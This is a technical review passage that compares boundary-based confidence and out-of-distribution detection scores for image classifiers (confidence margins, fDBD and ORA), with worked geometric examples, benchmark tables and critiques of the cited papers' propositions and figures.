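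### Margins on real networks

The main experiment used EVA, an ImageNet classifier with 88.76% accuracy. Liang and colleagues added corrupted copies of the test images, with 19 types of corruption such as noise and blur, and 17,256 photographs of unknown classes to the ordinary test set. Any answer on an unknown class counts as an error. The table gives AURC in percent, and the "most confident 10%" column averages the risk only up to 10% coverage.

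| Score | ID | ID, most confident 10% | ID + corrupted | ID + unknown classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence margin | 2.39 | 0.16 | 4.77 | 11.7 |
| Geometric margin | 2.43 | 0.27 | 4.78 | 11.6 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 3.38 | 3.20 | 5.93 | 12.6 |
| Maximum logit | 4.57 | 5.53 | 7.64 | 14.9 |
| Energy | 6.90 | 8.13 | 11.1 | 18.1 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.58 | 0.99 | 6.78 | 10.8 |

The margins do best whenever all the images come from known classes, and their lead is largest among the most confident answers. Among those answers, the average risk with softmax is 20 times that with the confidence margin. When unknown classes are added, nearest neighbours have the lowest overall AURC. When Liang and colleagues combined all the images, the margins did best again, at 5.43% compared with 6.56% for softmax and 7.16% for nearest neighbours. But unknown classes made up less than 2% of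 that mixture, so it mainly tests errors on corrupted images.

The confidence margin did not have this advantage on every task. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, it had an AURC of 10.2%, and softmax had 10.0%. Adding photographs from new locations changed these to 10.0% and 10.1%. Among the most confident 10% of answers on the combined photographs, softmax had a lower average risk, 1.38% against 1.84%. On Amazon product reviews, the confidence margin had an AURC of 12.5% and softmax 12.3%. Liang and colleagues also trained a network with a built-in component for deciding when to answer. The confidence margin matched this component on CIFAR-10, and both the confidence margin and softmax beat it on ImageNet.

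Heng and Soh tested the confidence margin on EVA again, and on a CLIP model that classifies an image by comparing it with a caption for each class. On EVA, the average normalised AURC over four ImageNet test sets was 0.172 for the margin and 0.264 for softmax. On CLIP, the averages over seven test sets were 0.200 and 0.387. On Amazon reviews, softmax was slightly better. By their theorem, softmax could not have done so much worse on EVA and CLIP if its probabilities had been accurate, so the large gaps are evidence of inaccurate probabilities in those networks as much as of good margins. Tuning the softmax scale on labelled images could in principle close the gap, because a large enough scale makes softmax rank images as the margin does, but the margin needs no tuning.

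These experiments support the idea that the lead over the closest rival predicts errors. None of them scored images by the class-pair distance, so they don't show whether dividing that lead by ‖w_f − w_c‖ would improve the prediction.

### Do errors lie near boundaries?

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, measured distance in pixels instead of features. Their score is the size of the smallest change to an image that alters the answer, measured by the largest change to any pixel value. In a ResNet-18, the median was 0.00089 for correctly classified images and 0.00017 for misclassified ones. Training the network to resist small malicious changes raised the medians to 0.0033 and 0.0005 but did not separate the two groups better, as AUROC went from 82.9% to 82.5%. An image's distance is therefore informative only when compared with the distances of other images from the same network. *From Out-of-Distribution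 Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) treats each possible next token in a language model as a class and reports a similar pattern, with the features of hallucinated responses lying closer to decision boundaries.

That errors lie closer to boundaries does not mean that distance predicts them better than softmax does. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, compared 19 existing scores on corrupted and otherwise unusual images of known classes. The only boundary-distance score among them was fDBD, which averages over all rivals. They did not test the confidence margin or the nearest boundary. Their AUROC percentages for predicting errors include:

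| Network | Training classes | Softmax | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.4 | 81.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | ImageNet | 83.2 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 79.2 | 80.1 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 78.7 | 80.0 |

Shin and Kim argue that softmax already contains most of the information about class separation that feature distances provide. In their experiment on ViT-B/16, they measured a feature's distance only to training features of its predicted class, instead of to all training features. This raised AUROC by 5.6 points when they used the distance alone, but by about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax. The experiment used distances to training features, so it applies only indirectly to boundary distances.

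Because the best score varies with the network, a user might want to choose one by testing several on labelled images. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) made ten such comparisons on pretrained image classifiers and found that identifying the best score with certainty for a pool of 10,000 images required 68–91% of the labels. Tolerating a small error in the choice still required 50–67%.

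### A distance that ignores the rivals

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) found that adding a feature distance to softmax confidence made error detection worse. He standardised each of the 512 feature dimensions, then measured the root-mean-square distance from an image's feature to the average feature of its predicted class, rather than to a decision boundary. The averages came from correctly classified images in a separate set of 1,000.

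This calculation does not use the rival classes. Suppose the average feature of class 1 in the three-class example is (3, 0). The unstandardised distance from this average to the feature (30, 0) is 27, which suggests low confidence. But (30, 0) is ten times as far from every boundary as the average feature is.

Gogulapati trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which misclassified 708 of the 10,000 test images. A logistic regression, fitted on another 1,000 images, combined the signals into an estimated probability of error:

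| Score | AUROC | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 92.3% | 8 |
| Distance to class average | 82.2% | 48 |
| Softmax probability + entropy | 92.4% | 8 |
| Softmax probability + entropy + distance | 88.1% | 34 |

Entropy here measures how evenly the softmax probabilities spread over the classes. Adding the distance lowered AUROC by 4.2 points. The 95% interval, 3.5 to 4.9 points, covers variation from the choice of test images but not between training runs, since there was only one. The method of combination may also have contributed to the drop. A regression could have given the distance almost no weight, but this one had only 76 errors to learn from, and it optimised the estimated probabilities rather than the ranking. Gogulapati suggests that noise in the distance reordered the many images with nearly identical high confidence.

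Heng and Soh got the opposite result with a different distance. They measured how much closer a feature was to training images that the network had classified correctly than to those it had misclassified. Combining this with the confidence margin lowered the average normalised AURC from 0.172 to 0.157 on EVA and from 0.200 to 0.163 on CLIP. Their distance uses the network's past errors directly, whereas the one in *ShiftGuard* measures only how typical a feature is of its predicted class.

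## Second view: average distance to all boundaries, relative to the training mean

The margins in the previous section mainly predict errors on known classes, whereas fDBD is designed to detect images of unknown classes. It averages the feature's distances to all C − 1 boundaries between the predicted class and the other classes, then divides that average by the feature's distance from the training mean.

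### Two observations about features

Liu and Qin expected ID features to lie further from the boundaries than OOD features, because a classifier should be more decisive about the kinds of image it learned from. To check this, they sorted each image's boundary distances from nearest to furthest and plotted them rank by rank. ID features tended to lie further away in a ResNet-18 and a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, and in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

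Demirel and colleagues found the same tendency in a much smaller network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST as the OOD set. The mean boundary distance was 5.86 for digits and 4.77 for clothing, with standard deviations of 0.62 and 0.82. If both sets of distances were normally distributed, a random digit would be further from the boundary than a random item of clothing about 86% of the time. The two sets overlap considerably, even though digits and clothing look very different.

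Demirel and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy training aligns the features of known classes with those classes' weight vectors, which moves the features away from the boundaries. Unfamiliar images lack the patterns that produce this alignment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) also supports the tendency, using a different measurement: the smallest change that moves an image into a chosen rival class.

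Liu and Qin's second observation concerns a feature's deviation, their term for its distance ‖z − μ‖ from the training mean. They grouped CIFAR-10 and OOD images by deviation and found that the average boundary distance rose with deviation for both. An OOD feature far from the mean could therefore have the same average boundary distance as an ID feature near the mean. Among features with similar deviations, ID features lay further from the boundaries, and the ID and OOD distances overlapped much less. Liu and Qin concluded that a detector should compare images at equal deviation, and they chose to divide the average boundary distance by the deviation as a simple approximation.

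### Computing the score

With d_c for the boundary distance to rival class c, and f for the predicted class, the score is

fDBD(z) = [1/(C − 1)] Σ_{c≠f} d_c / ‖z − μ‖

A higher value means more confidence that the image is ID. The detector works as follows:

1. Before it handles any new images, compute μ by averaging the penultimate features of the training images, and compute the length ‖w_f − w_c‖ for every pair of classes.
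2. Run the network on the new image to get its feature z and its logits.
3. Compute the C − 1 boundary distances from the logits and the stored lengths.
4. Average these distances and divide by ‖z − μ‖.
5. Flag the image as OOD if the result is below the threshold.

In the three-class example, suppose the training mean is at the origin. The feature (3, 2) has boundary distances 0.707 and 3.479, which average 2.093. Its distance from the mean is √13 = 3.606, so its score is 2.093/3.606 = 0.580.

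Dividing by the deviation from the training mean can correct a fault of the plain average, which ranks (10, 9) above (3, −1). Their average distances are 6.52 and 2.68, and their deviations are 13.45 and 3.16. The resulting fDBD scores are 0.48 and 0.85, so (3, −1) now has the higher confidence. The division also removes the units, so two networks that differ only in the scale of their features, with the heads adjusted to give the same logits, produce the same scores.

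Step 3 takes order C operations, and computing the deviation in step 4 takes order P, where P is the feature dimension. The extra computation per image is therefore of order C + P, or about 500 operations for a CIFAR-10 network with 512-dimensional features. A direct nearest-neighbour search compares the feature with all N training features, which takes at least order NP operations, or about 26 million for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The Mahalanobis score takes order CP² operations, or about 2.6 million. In Liu and Qin's timings, nearest neighbours took 1.95 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image and fDBD took 0.53.

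fDBD also has no settings to tune. It does need the training mean, so a user who has only the trained network and no training images cannot compute it exactly.

### A cosine plus a correction for the mean

Each term of the average has a simple geometric meaning. Let n_c be the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary between f and c and points to the predicted class's side. Let m_c be the training mean's own distance to that boundary, with a positive sign if the mean is on the predicted class's side and a negative sign otherwise:

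m_c = [(w_f − w_c)·μ + b_f − b_c] / ‖w_f − w_c‖

Moving from μ to z changes the signed distance to the boundary from m_c to d_c. The change is n_c·(z − μ), which equals ‖z − μ‖ times the cosine of the angle φ_c between n_c and z − μ. Dividing by the deviation gives

d_c / ‖z − μ‖ = cos φ_c + m_c / ‖z − μ‖

The cosine depends only on the feature's direction from the mean. It is highest when the feature has moved straight away from the boundary. In the example with the mean at the origin, every boundary passes through the mean, so both corrections are zero. The two cosines are 0.196 and 0.965, and their average is again 0.580.

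Now move the training mean to (1, 0), inside the region of class 1. The deviation of (3, 2) falls to 2.828, and the terms change to

| Rival class | Cosine | m_c | m_c / deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.707 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0.894 | 0.949 | 0.335 | 1.230 |

The score is now 0.740. The class 2 term comes entirely from the position of the mean, because the feature and the mean are equally far from that boundary.

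The correction shrinks as features move away from the mean, but close to the mean it can dominate the score. With the same mean, the feature (1.1, 0) has an average boundary distance of 0.911. Its deviation is 0.1, so its score is 9.11, more than twelve times the score of (3, 2). Features are unlikely to lie this close to the mean in a space of hundreds of dimensions, but a milder bias can still occur. If the mean lies inside one class's region, every correction is positive for images that the network assigns to that class, and the corrections are largest for the images with the smallest deviations.

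Under complete neural collapse the mean is equally far from every class mean, so it lies on all the boundaries and the corrections disappear. The weight vectors then form the symmetric frame, and averaging the cosines gives

fDBD(z) = √(C / (2(C − 1))) · cos(w_f, z − μ)

The score is then the cosine of the angle between the centred feature and the predicted class's weight vector, times a constant (0.745 for ten classes, 0.707 for a thousand). Liu and Qin's other detector, NCI (*Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, 2023), multiplies this cosine by the length of the weight vector and usually adds a term for the size of the feature. Without the added term, NCI and fDBD would rank images identically in a fully collapsed network. They differ on real networks because the weight vectors have unequal lengths and angles and the mean is not on every boundary.

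### The 2024 results

Liu and Qin tested fDBD on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 94.21% accuracy, and on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with 76.65%. Both had ordinary cross-entropy training. The ID images were 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and each benchmark had its four usual OOD sets. ViM, one of the rival methods, combines the energy score with the size of the feature in directions that the training features barely use. The averages over the OOD sets, in percent, were:

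| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60.78 | 90.14 | 66.95 | 81.99 |
| Energy | 44.88 | 91.83 | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 36.35 | 86.99 | 87.43 | 55.17 |
| Nearest neighbours | 33.66 | 94.15 | 53.97 | 85.01 |
| ViM | 32.24 | 94.05 | 62.91 | 85.93 |
| fDBD | 31.09 | 94.20 | 51.19 | 89.26 |

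fDBD had the best average in every column, mainly because it had no very bad result. By FPR95 it was not the best method on any of the four CIFAR-10 sets, and on ImageNet it was the best only on iNaturalist. On the patterned surfaces of Texture, fDBD accepted 37.50% of OOD images at the ImageNet threshold, while nearest neighbours accepted 11.77%. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC lead over nearest neighbours was only 0.05 points. The evidence for an advantage in accuracy is therefore stronger on ImageNet, while the advantage in speed over nearest neighbours holds on both.

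Contrastive training lowered fDBD's average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 31.09% to 11.85%. This drop is far larger than the gaps between fDBD, ViM and nearest neighbours in the table. On the same contrastively trained network, nearest neighbours had an FPR95 of 12.18% and a slightly higher AUROC than fDBD (97.86% against 97.60%).

On ImageNet with contrastive training, fDBD averages 32.79%, not the 37.79% that Liu and Qin print. Their four individual results are 17.27%, 42.30%, 49.77% and 21.83%, and Demirel and colleagues give the average as 32.78%. The correct average puts fDBD almost six points ahead of nearest neighbours (38.47%), instead of less than one.

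*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) offers a reason why contrastive training helps so much. It argues that fDBD depends heavily on how well the features separate the classes, and that good separation is hard to achieve with many classes or limited network capacity. In its CIFAR experiments, fDBD was the second-best method on both a DenseNet and a WideResNet. The paper's own method, which adjusts a distance to the training features for each new image, had an average FPR95 that was 9.9% lower than fDBD's on the DenseNet and 19.6% lower on the WideResNet.

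fDBD's success on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to another network of the same design. In their paper on NCI, Liu and Qin tested it on the ResNet-18 from OpenOOD, which has 95.06% accuracy, with six OOD sets. Its average AUROC was 89.36%, slightly below softmax at 89.83% and well below nearest neighbours at 92.18%. SVHN appears in both experiments and allows a direct comparison. From the first ResNet-18 to the second, fDBD's AUROC on SVHN fell from 96.07% to 87.45%, while that of softmax hardly changed, from 91.29% to 91.46%.

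fDBD kept its advantage over softmax on ImageNet. Its average AUROC over five OOD sets, including the two standard near-OOD sets, was 86.05%, compared with 81.55% for softmax. By FPR95, fDBD did worse than softmax on CIFAR-10 (45.54% against 37.20%) and better on ImageNet (43.48% against 57.14%). AUROC is the safer comparison here because the softmax figures come from OpenOOD, which counts OOD images as positive when it computes FPR95.

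### Changing the features first

Activation shaping changes the penultimate feature before a detector computes its score, to lower confidence on OOD images. Three such methods were in common use when fDBD appeared. ReAct caps the feature's values at a threshold. ASH enlarges the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Scale multiplies all the values by one factor, which depends on how much of the feature's total comes from its largest values.

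Liu and Qin combined each method with fDBD and with energy on the ImageNet ResNet-50. They used the percentile settings recommended for each method, and for fDBD they also applied the shaping to the training mean. The average FPR95 in percent was:

| Score | No shaping | ReAct | ASH | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41 | 31.43 | 22.80 | 20.02 |
| fDBD | 51.19 | 30.39 | 24.44 | 20.85 |

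Without shaping, fDBD leads by more than seven points. The lead shrinks to one point with ReAct, and energy is slightly better with ASH and Scale. The order is the same under AUROC, where energy reaches 95.70% with Scale and fDBD reaches 95.61%. A user willing to choose a percentile therefore has little reason to prefer fDBD over energy on this network.

The gain from Scale is surprising given the decomposition, because multiplying a feature by a positive number does not change its direction from the origin. If the training mean and the biases were zero, fDBD would give the same score before and after scaling. The fall from 51.19% to 20.85% must therefore come from the mean and the biases. One possibility is that the scaling factor, which differs from image to image, changes the feature's direction from the mean. Liu and Qin report the gain without analysing its source.

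Shaping does not help everywhere. In the NCI experiments on the OpenOOD ResNet-18, ASH lowered energy's average AUROC from 90.00% to 77.41%, and Scale lowered it to 86.01%. Liu and Qin did not report fDBD with shaping on CIFAR-10, so fDBD's ImageNet results with ASH and Scale may not apply to CIFAR-10.

### Propositions 5.1 and 5.2

Liu and Qin also give a theoretical argument for fDBD, using a simplified model of feature space. Each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The class means form the symmetric frame around the origin, and the classifier picks the class whose mean has the largest dot product with the feature. ID features occupy a "dense region" within 2σ of their class mean, which lies entirely inside that class's decision region, and OOD features lie outside all the dense regions. The first two propositions concern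 the distance to the nearest boundary, although fDBD averages the distances to all boundaries.

Proposition 5.1 states that the distance to the nearest boundary, averaged over all points at distance r from the mean, grows with r. This follows because every boundary in the model passes through the origin, so multiplying a feature by a number greater than 1 multiplies all its boundary distances by the same number. The same argument applies to the average boundary distance, and it doesn't depend on the Gaussians or the symmetric frame. It does require the mean to lie on every boundary. If the mean is inside a class's region instead, the average can fall at first as features move away from the mean, because many of them are moving towards a boundary.

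By Proposition 5.2, ID features (those inside the dense regions) are on average further from the nearest boundary than OOD features (those outside) at the same distance r from the mean, for r between σ and 5σ. The proof uses a path along the sphere of radius r, from the direction of a class mean to a boundary. The distance to the boundary shrinks along the whole path, and the path leaves the dense region before it reaches the boundary, so the distances are larger on the ID part.

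In the symmetric frame, the average boundary distance at a fixed r is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the feature and its class mean. The dense region contains exactly the points on the sphere where this cosine is above some value, so every point inside it has a larger average distance than every point outside. The proposition's use of the nearest boundary is therefore not a serious problem.

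The dense region is a serious problem because, under the model's assumptions, it would exclude almost every ID feature it is supposed to contain. The squared distance from a Gaussian's centre is the sum of P squared coordinates, each averaging σ², so a typical point is about σ√P from the centre. In two dimensions, 86% of points are within 2σ, but in 512 dimensions a typical point is 22.6σ away, give or take about 0.7σ, and practically none are within 2σ.

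The range of r has the same problem. If the class means are 3σ from the overall mean, a sphere around the overall mean meets the dense regions for r between σ and 5σ. A typical ID feature would then have a deviation of √(3² + 512) σ, or 22.8σ, which is far outside that range.

Real features may not vary equally in all 512 directions, and only nine directions affect the boundary distances of a ten-class network. But even in nine dimensions, only about 9% of a Gaussian's points are within 2σ of its centre. Only the geometric part of the argument holds. At equal deviation in a symmetric frame, features that point more directly towards a class mean are further from the boundaries. The model assumes that ID features point more directly towards a class mean than OOD features do, and only experiments can show whether this is true.

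### Proposition B.1 and the difference between conditioning and dividing

Proposition B.1 is meant to explain why taking deviation into account helps. Let x be a feature's deviation and y its boundary distance, with joint distribution f for ID images and g for OOD images. The proposition assumes that x has the same distribution in both groups, so that deviation alone cannot separate them. It then states that

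KL(f_y ‖ g_y) ≤ KL(f_{y|x} ‖ g_{y|x})

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The left side compares the boundary distances of ID and OOD images without regard to deviation. The right side compares them at each value of the deviation and averages the results over the ID images.

The proof splits the divergence between the joint distributions into the divergence for x plus the divergence for y given x, and also into the divergence for y plus the divergence for x given y. The divergence for x is zero by assumption, and the divergence for x given y cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. The assumption is roughly right on ImageNet, where deviation alone had an AUROC between 42% and 59% on the four OOD sets.

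The proposition is correct, but it concerns conditioning on the deviation, which means comparing each image only with others that have the same deviation. fDBD instead divides by the deviation and applies a single threshold to all images. Dividing combines two numbers into one, which can lose information that conditioning would keep.

Suppose every ID image has a boundary distance of 2 and every OOD image has a boundary distance of 1. In each group, half of the images have a deviation of 1 and the other half have a deviation of 2. The assumption of the proposition holds, and the boundary distance separates the groups perfectly, both on its own and among images with the same deviation. Dividing by the deviation gives ID scores of 2 and 1 and OOD scores of 1 and 0.5. An ID image with a deviation of 2 then ties with an OOD image with a deviation of 1. Counting ties as half, AUROC drops from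 100% to 87.5%.

Division has the same effect as conditioning when boundary distance is proportional to deviation, because the ratio then doesn't depend on deviation. By the decomposition above, along any fixed direction, the distance to a boundary is proportional to deviation only if the training mean lies on that boundary. If it doesn't, division leaves the correction m_c/‖z − μ‖, which still varies with deviation. Division improved AUROC on all four ImageNet OOD sets in Liu and Qin's comparison, but Proposition B.1 does not guarantee an improvement on other networks.

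## Third view: the angle between a feature and its projection

The two lengths in fDBD's ratio, the boundary distance and the deviation, are sides of a triangle with corners at the training mean μ, the feature z and the projected point q_c. ORA measures the angle at μ for each rival class and uses the largest angle as the confidence score. *Look Around and Find Out* (Demirel, Fumero and Locatello, 2024) introduced the score as LAFO. Demirel and colleagues renamed it ORA in the revised paper, published at NeurIPS in 2025.

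### The angle at the training mean

For each rival class c, the angle is

θ_c = arccos [ (z − μ)·(q_c − μ) / (‖z − μ‖ ‖q_c − μ‖) ]

and the score is

ORA(z) = max_{c≠f} θ_c

A higher score means more confidence that the image is ID. In the three-class example with the training mean at the origin, the feature (3, 2) lies 33.7° above the horizontal axis. The projected point for class 2, (2.5, 2.5), lies at 45°, so its angle with the feature is 11.3°. The projected point for class 3, (−0.3, 0.9), lies at 108.4°, so its angle with the feature is 74.7°, which is the score.

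Demirel and colleagues expect ID images to have both larger angles and larger boundary distances because it takes a larger change to alter their labels. They keep the largest angle because it corresponds to the class that the image is least likely to belong to.

The angle also depends on the point it is measured from. Suppose every feature in the example moves 10 units to the right, and the biases change to keep the logits, and therefore the classifier's decisions, the same. The largest angle measured from the origin then falls from 74.7° to 3.4°. The largest angle measured from the training mean, which moves with the features, is still 74.7°.

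### The algorithm

ORA needs a trained network and the training mean, and it has no settings to tune. For each image, the algorithm of Demirel and colleagues takes these steps:

1. Run the network to get the feature z and the predicted class f.
2. Start with a score of minus infinity.
3. For each other class c, compute the projected point q_c and the angle θ_c.
4. Replace the score with θ_c whenever θ_c is larger.
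5. After the last class, compare the score with the threshold and flag the image as OOD if it is lower.

Taken literally, step 3 constructs a whole vector for every rival class. That is about two million numbers per image for an ImageNet ResNet-50, which has 2,048-dimensional features. But the projected points aren't necessary. Write r for the deviation ‖z − μ‖ and, as before, d_c and m_c for the signed distances of the feature and the training mean to the boundary. The angle then follows from these three numbers:

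cos θ_c = (r² − d_c² + d_c m_c) / (r √(r² − d_c² + 2 d_c m_c))

The values of m_c don't depend on the image, so a detector can store them in advance. The extra work per image is then of order C + P, the same as for fDBD.

### The law of sines

In any triangle, dividing a side by the sine of the opposite angle gives the same result for all three sides. The side opposite θ_c is the boundary distance. Let α_c be the angle at the projected point, which is opposite the side from the training mean to the feature. Then

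d_c / sin θ_c = ‖z − μ‖ / sin α_c

and rearranging gives

d_c / ‖z − μ‖ = sin θ_c / sin α_c

The left-hand side is the ratio that fDBD averages over the rival classes. In an appendix, Demirel and colleagues place θ at the feature and α at the training mean. This contradicts their definition of θ, and the equation does not hold with the angles at those corners.

They also describe the angle as proportional to the boundary distance. By the equation above, this is approximately true for small angles, but only among features with the same deviation and α.

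For any boundary that passes through the training mean, θ and fDBD's ratio rank features identically. The line from the feature to its projected point meets the boundary at a right angle, and the line from the projected point to the mean runs along the boundary. So α is 90°, sin α is 1, and the ratio is sin θ. Because θ is another angle of the same right-angled triangle, it is below 90°, where the sine rises with the angle. In the example with the mean at the origin, the sines of 11.3° and 74.7° are 0.196 and 0.965, the two ratios that fDBD averages.

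If the training mean is at (1, 0) instead, inside the region of class 1, the same feature gives

| Rival class | θ | α | sin θ | sin α | sin θ / sin α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.0° | 76.0° | 0.243 | 0.970 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 100.3° | 53.1° | 0.984 | 0.800 | 1.230 |

The ORA score is now 100.3°. Above 90°, the sine falls as the angle grows, so ranking by θ can differ from both ranking by sin θ and ranking by the ratio.

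How far sin α falls below 1 depends on the position of the mean. Let t_c be the length of the part of z − μ that runs parallel to the boundary. Then

sin α_c = t_c / √(t_c² + m_c²)

This formula does not include the boundary distance, so α stays the same if a feature moves straight towards or away from the boundary. When the feature has moved much further along the boundary than the mean's distance from it, sin α is close to 1. For instance, if t_c is five times the size of m_c, sin α is 0.98.

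### Does sin α add noise?

Demirel and colleagues argue that dividing by sin α makes fDBD worse. They say α mainly reflects the size of the deviation, which can vary with properties like brightness and contrast that have little to do with whether the class is familiar. If sin α varies in the same way for ID and OOD images, dividing by it adds variation to the score without helping to separate the two.

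Demirel and colleagues support this with histograms. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the values of sin α are nearly the same for CIFAR-10 and Texture images. For ImageNet, they plot sin α, sin θ and their ratio, with iNaturalist and SUN as the OOD sets. The histograms of sin α again overlap heavily, while the other two quantities separate ID from OOD images much better. They judge that sin θ alone gives the best separation.

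Overlapping histograms show that sin α is a poor detector by itself, but they don't show that it makes the score worse. If sin α were close to 1 for nearly every image, its histograms would overlap just as much, and dividing by it would hardly change the score.

Another experiment by Demirel and colleagues suggests that the harm is negligible. On networks with supervised contrastive training, they averaged the angles θ over the rival classes instead of taking the largest. This version has no sin α, yet its average FPR95 was 11.84% on CIFAR-10 and 32.76% on ImageNet, compared with 11.85% and 32.78% for fDBD. The AUROC figures differ by only 0.01 points on each benchmark.

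ORA reaches 10.97% and 25.04% on the same networks, so nearly all of its advantage over fDBD must come from taking the largest angle. Demirel and colleagues cite that advantage as confirmation that sin α is harmful, but their comparison both removes sin α and replaces the average with the maximum. sin α may still matter more for the single boundary that ORA uses than on average. Comparing the largest angle with the largest ratio would settle this.

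### Features on different scales

Demirel and colleagues prove that rescaling a network's features leaves the angles unchanged. They consider two networks with the same linear head, where the second network's features are always k times those of the first. The second network's projected points and training mean are then also k times as far from the origin. This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the cosine by k², so θ is the same in both networks, but every boundary distance is k times as long in the second.

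The proof assumes a head without biases. With biases, the result holds only if the boundaries move outwards with the features, which requires the biases to grow by a factor of k too. Suppose class 1 in the example has a bias of 3 and the mean is at the origin. The angle for class 2 is then 28.0°. Doubling the feature to (6, 4) without changing the bias reduces the angle to 19.8°, and doubling the bias as well restores it to 28.0°.

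fDBD has the same property under the same conditions, so scale invariance is an argument for ORA over plain boundary distances, but not over fDBD.

Unlike fDBD, ORA has a maximum, 180°, which limits the scores of features close to the training mean. With the mean at (1, 0), the feature (1.1, 0) has a very high fDBD score of 9.11, but its ORA score is 159.7°, compared with 100.3° for (3, 2). But ORA is sensitive to direction this close to the mean. At (0.9, 0), on the other side of the mean, it drops to 39.3°, while fDBD is still 7.45.

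Demirel and colleagues also credit these invariances with making ORA compatible with activation shaping. On the contrastively trained ImageNet network, Scale lowered ORA's average FPR95 from 25.04% to 23.34%, ASH to 23.47% and ReAct to 20.36%. ReAct's larger gain makes sense geometrically, because capping individual values changes the feature's direction from the origin, while Scale leaves that direction unchanged.

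They report that ORA without shaping beats ReAct on ImageNet by 6.39 points. But the ReAct figure, 31.43%, matches the one Liu and Qin give for ReAct with the energy score on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. ORA therefore seems to have had the benefit of contrastive training in this comparison, while ReAct did not.

### Adding scores across networks

Networks can make different mistakes, so combining their scores may detect more OOD images than any of them does alone. Raw boundary distances are awkward to add because a network with larger features would dominate the total. Demirel and colleagues simply add the ORA scores of three ImageNet networks: an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a contrastively trained one, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The FPR95 in percent was:

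| ORA score from | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.88 | 54.30 | 61.79 | 27.34 | 44.58 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 12.27 | 31.80 | 40.71 | 15.39 | 25.04 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.81 | 48.98 | 54.60 | 44.31 | 39.92 |
| Sum of all three | 2.77 | 30.21 | 42.52 | 14.63 | 22.53 |

At the strict threshold used for FPR95, the sum improved the average by 2.51 points over the best single network, but about 95% of that gain came from iNaturalist, which contains images of plants and animals. On Places, the sum was slightly worse than the contrastive network alone. AUROC improved more evenly, rising on all four sets and from 94.26% to 96.41% on average, so the sum ranks ID and OOD images better in general.

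Summing fDBD scores also lowered the average FPR95, from 32.78% for the best network to 31.05%. The improvement came entirely from iNaturalist, as the sum had a higher FPR95 than the contrastive network on each of the other three sets. AUROC again rose on all four sets.

Scale invariance alone doesn't make the scores of two networks comparable. It removes the effect of feature size, but one network may still have wider angles than another for equally familiar images, or angles that vary more from image to image. A plain sum gives more influence to the network whose angles vary more. One could instead standardise each network's scores on a set of ID images before adding them, which would also work for scores that aren't scale-invariant. ORA has the advantage of not needing this step. Running three networks on every image takes far more computation than calculating any of these scores.

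### Boundaries from text

CLIP can classify images without a trained linear head. It turns a short text for each class into a vector and picks the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity with the image's feature.

Demirel and colleagues build the class-pair boundaries from these text vectors. Let t_1 and t_2 be the vectors for two classes, both scaled to length 1. A feature has the same cosine similarity to both when z·t_1 = z·t_2, so the boundary is

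(t_1 − t_2)·z = 0

This is the equation of an ordinary class-pair boundary, with the text vectors as weight vectors and no biases. With u = (t_1 − t_2)/‖t_1 − t_2‖, the projected point is

q = z − (z·u)u

For example, if the text vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the feature is (0.8, 0.6), its similarities to them are 0.8 and 0.6. The projected point is (0.7, 0.7), which is equally similar to both texts. ORA then measures the angle between the feature and this point, as seen from the training mean. The user doesn't need to train a head, but still needs some training images to compute the mean. All the boundaries pass through the origin, but the mean generally does not lie there, so sin α need not be 1.

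They tested both kinds of boundary on a large CLIP model, with ImageNet as the ID set. For the comparison, they trained a linear head on CLIP's image features. The FPR95 in percent was:

| Score | Boundaries | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Texture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | text | 9.31 | 22.32 | 29.15 | 40.12 | 25.23 |
| ORA | text | 14.12 | 22.97 | 28.01 | 38.28 | 25.85 |
| fDBD | trained head | 5.62 | 32.18 | 35.74 | 27.13 | 25.17 |
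| ORA | trained head | 6.66 | 30.35 | 33.79 | 24.95 | 23.94 |

fDBD has a slightly lower average with text boundaries, and ORA has a slightly lower one with a trained head. ORA's large lead on the contrastively trained ResNet-50 does not reappear here, even though CLIP's training is also contrastive.

Training a head has large effects on individual sets, but they go in opposite directions, so the averages differ little. Text boundaries are much better than a trained head's on the scene collections SUN and Places, and much worse on iNaturalist and Texture. One possible reason for their advantage on scenes is that a head trained on photographs also learns the backgrounds in which objects usually appear, so it scores scenery as more familiar than boundaries built from class names do.

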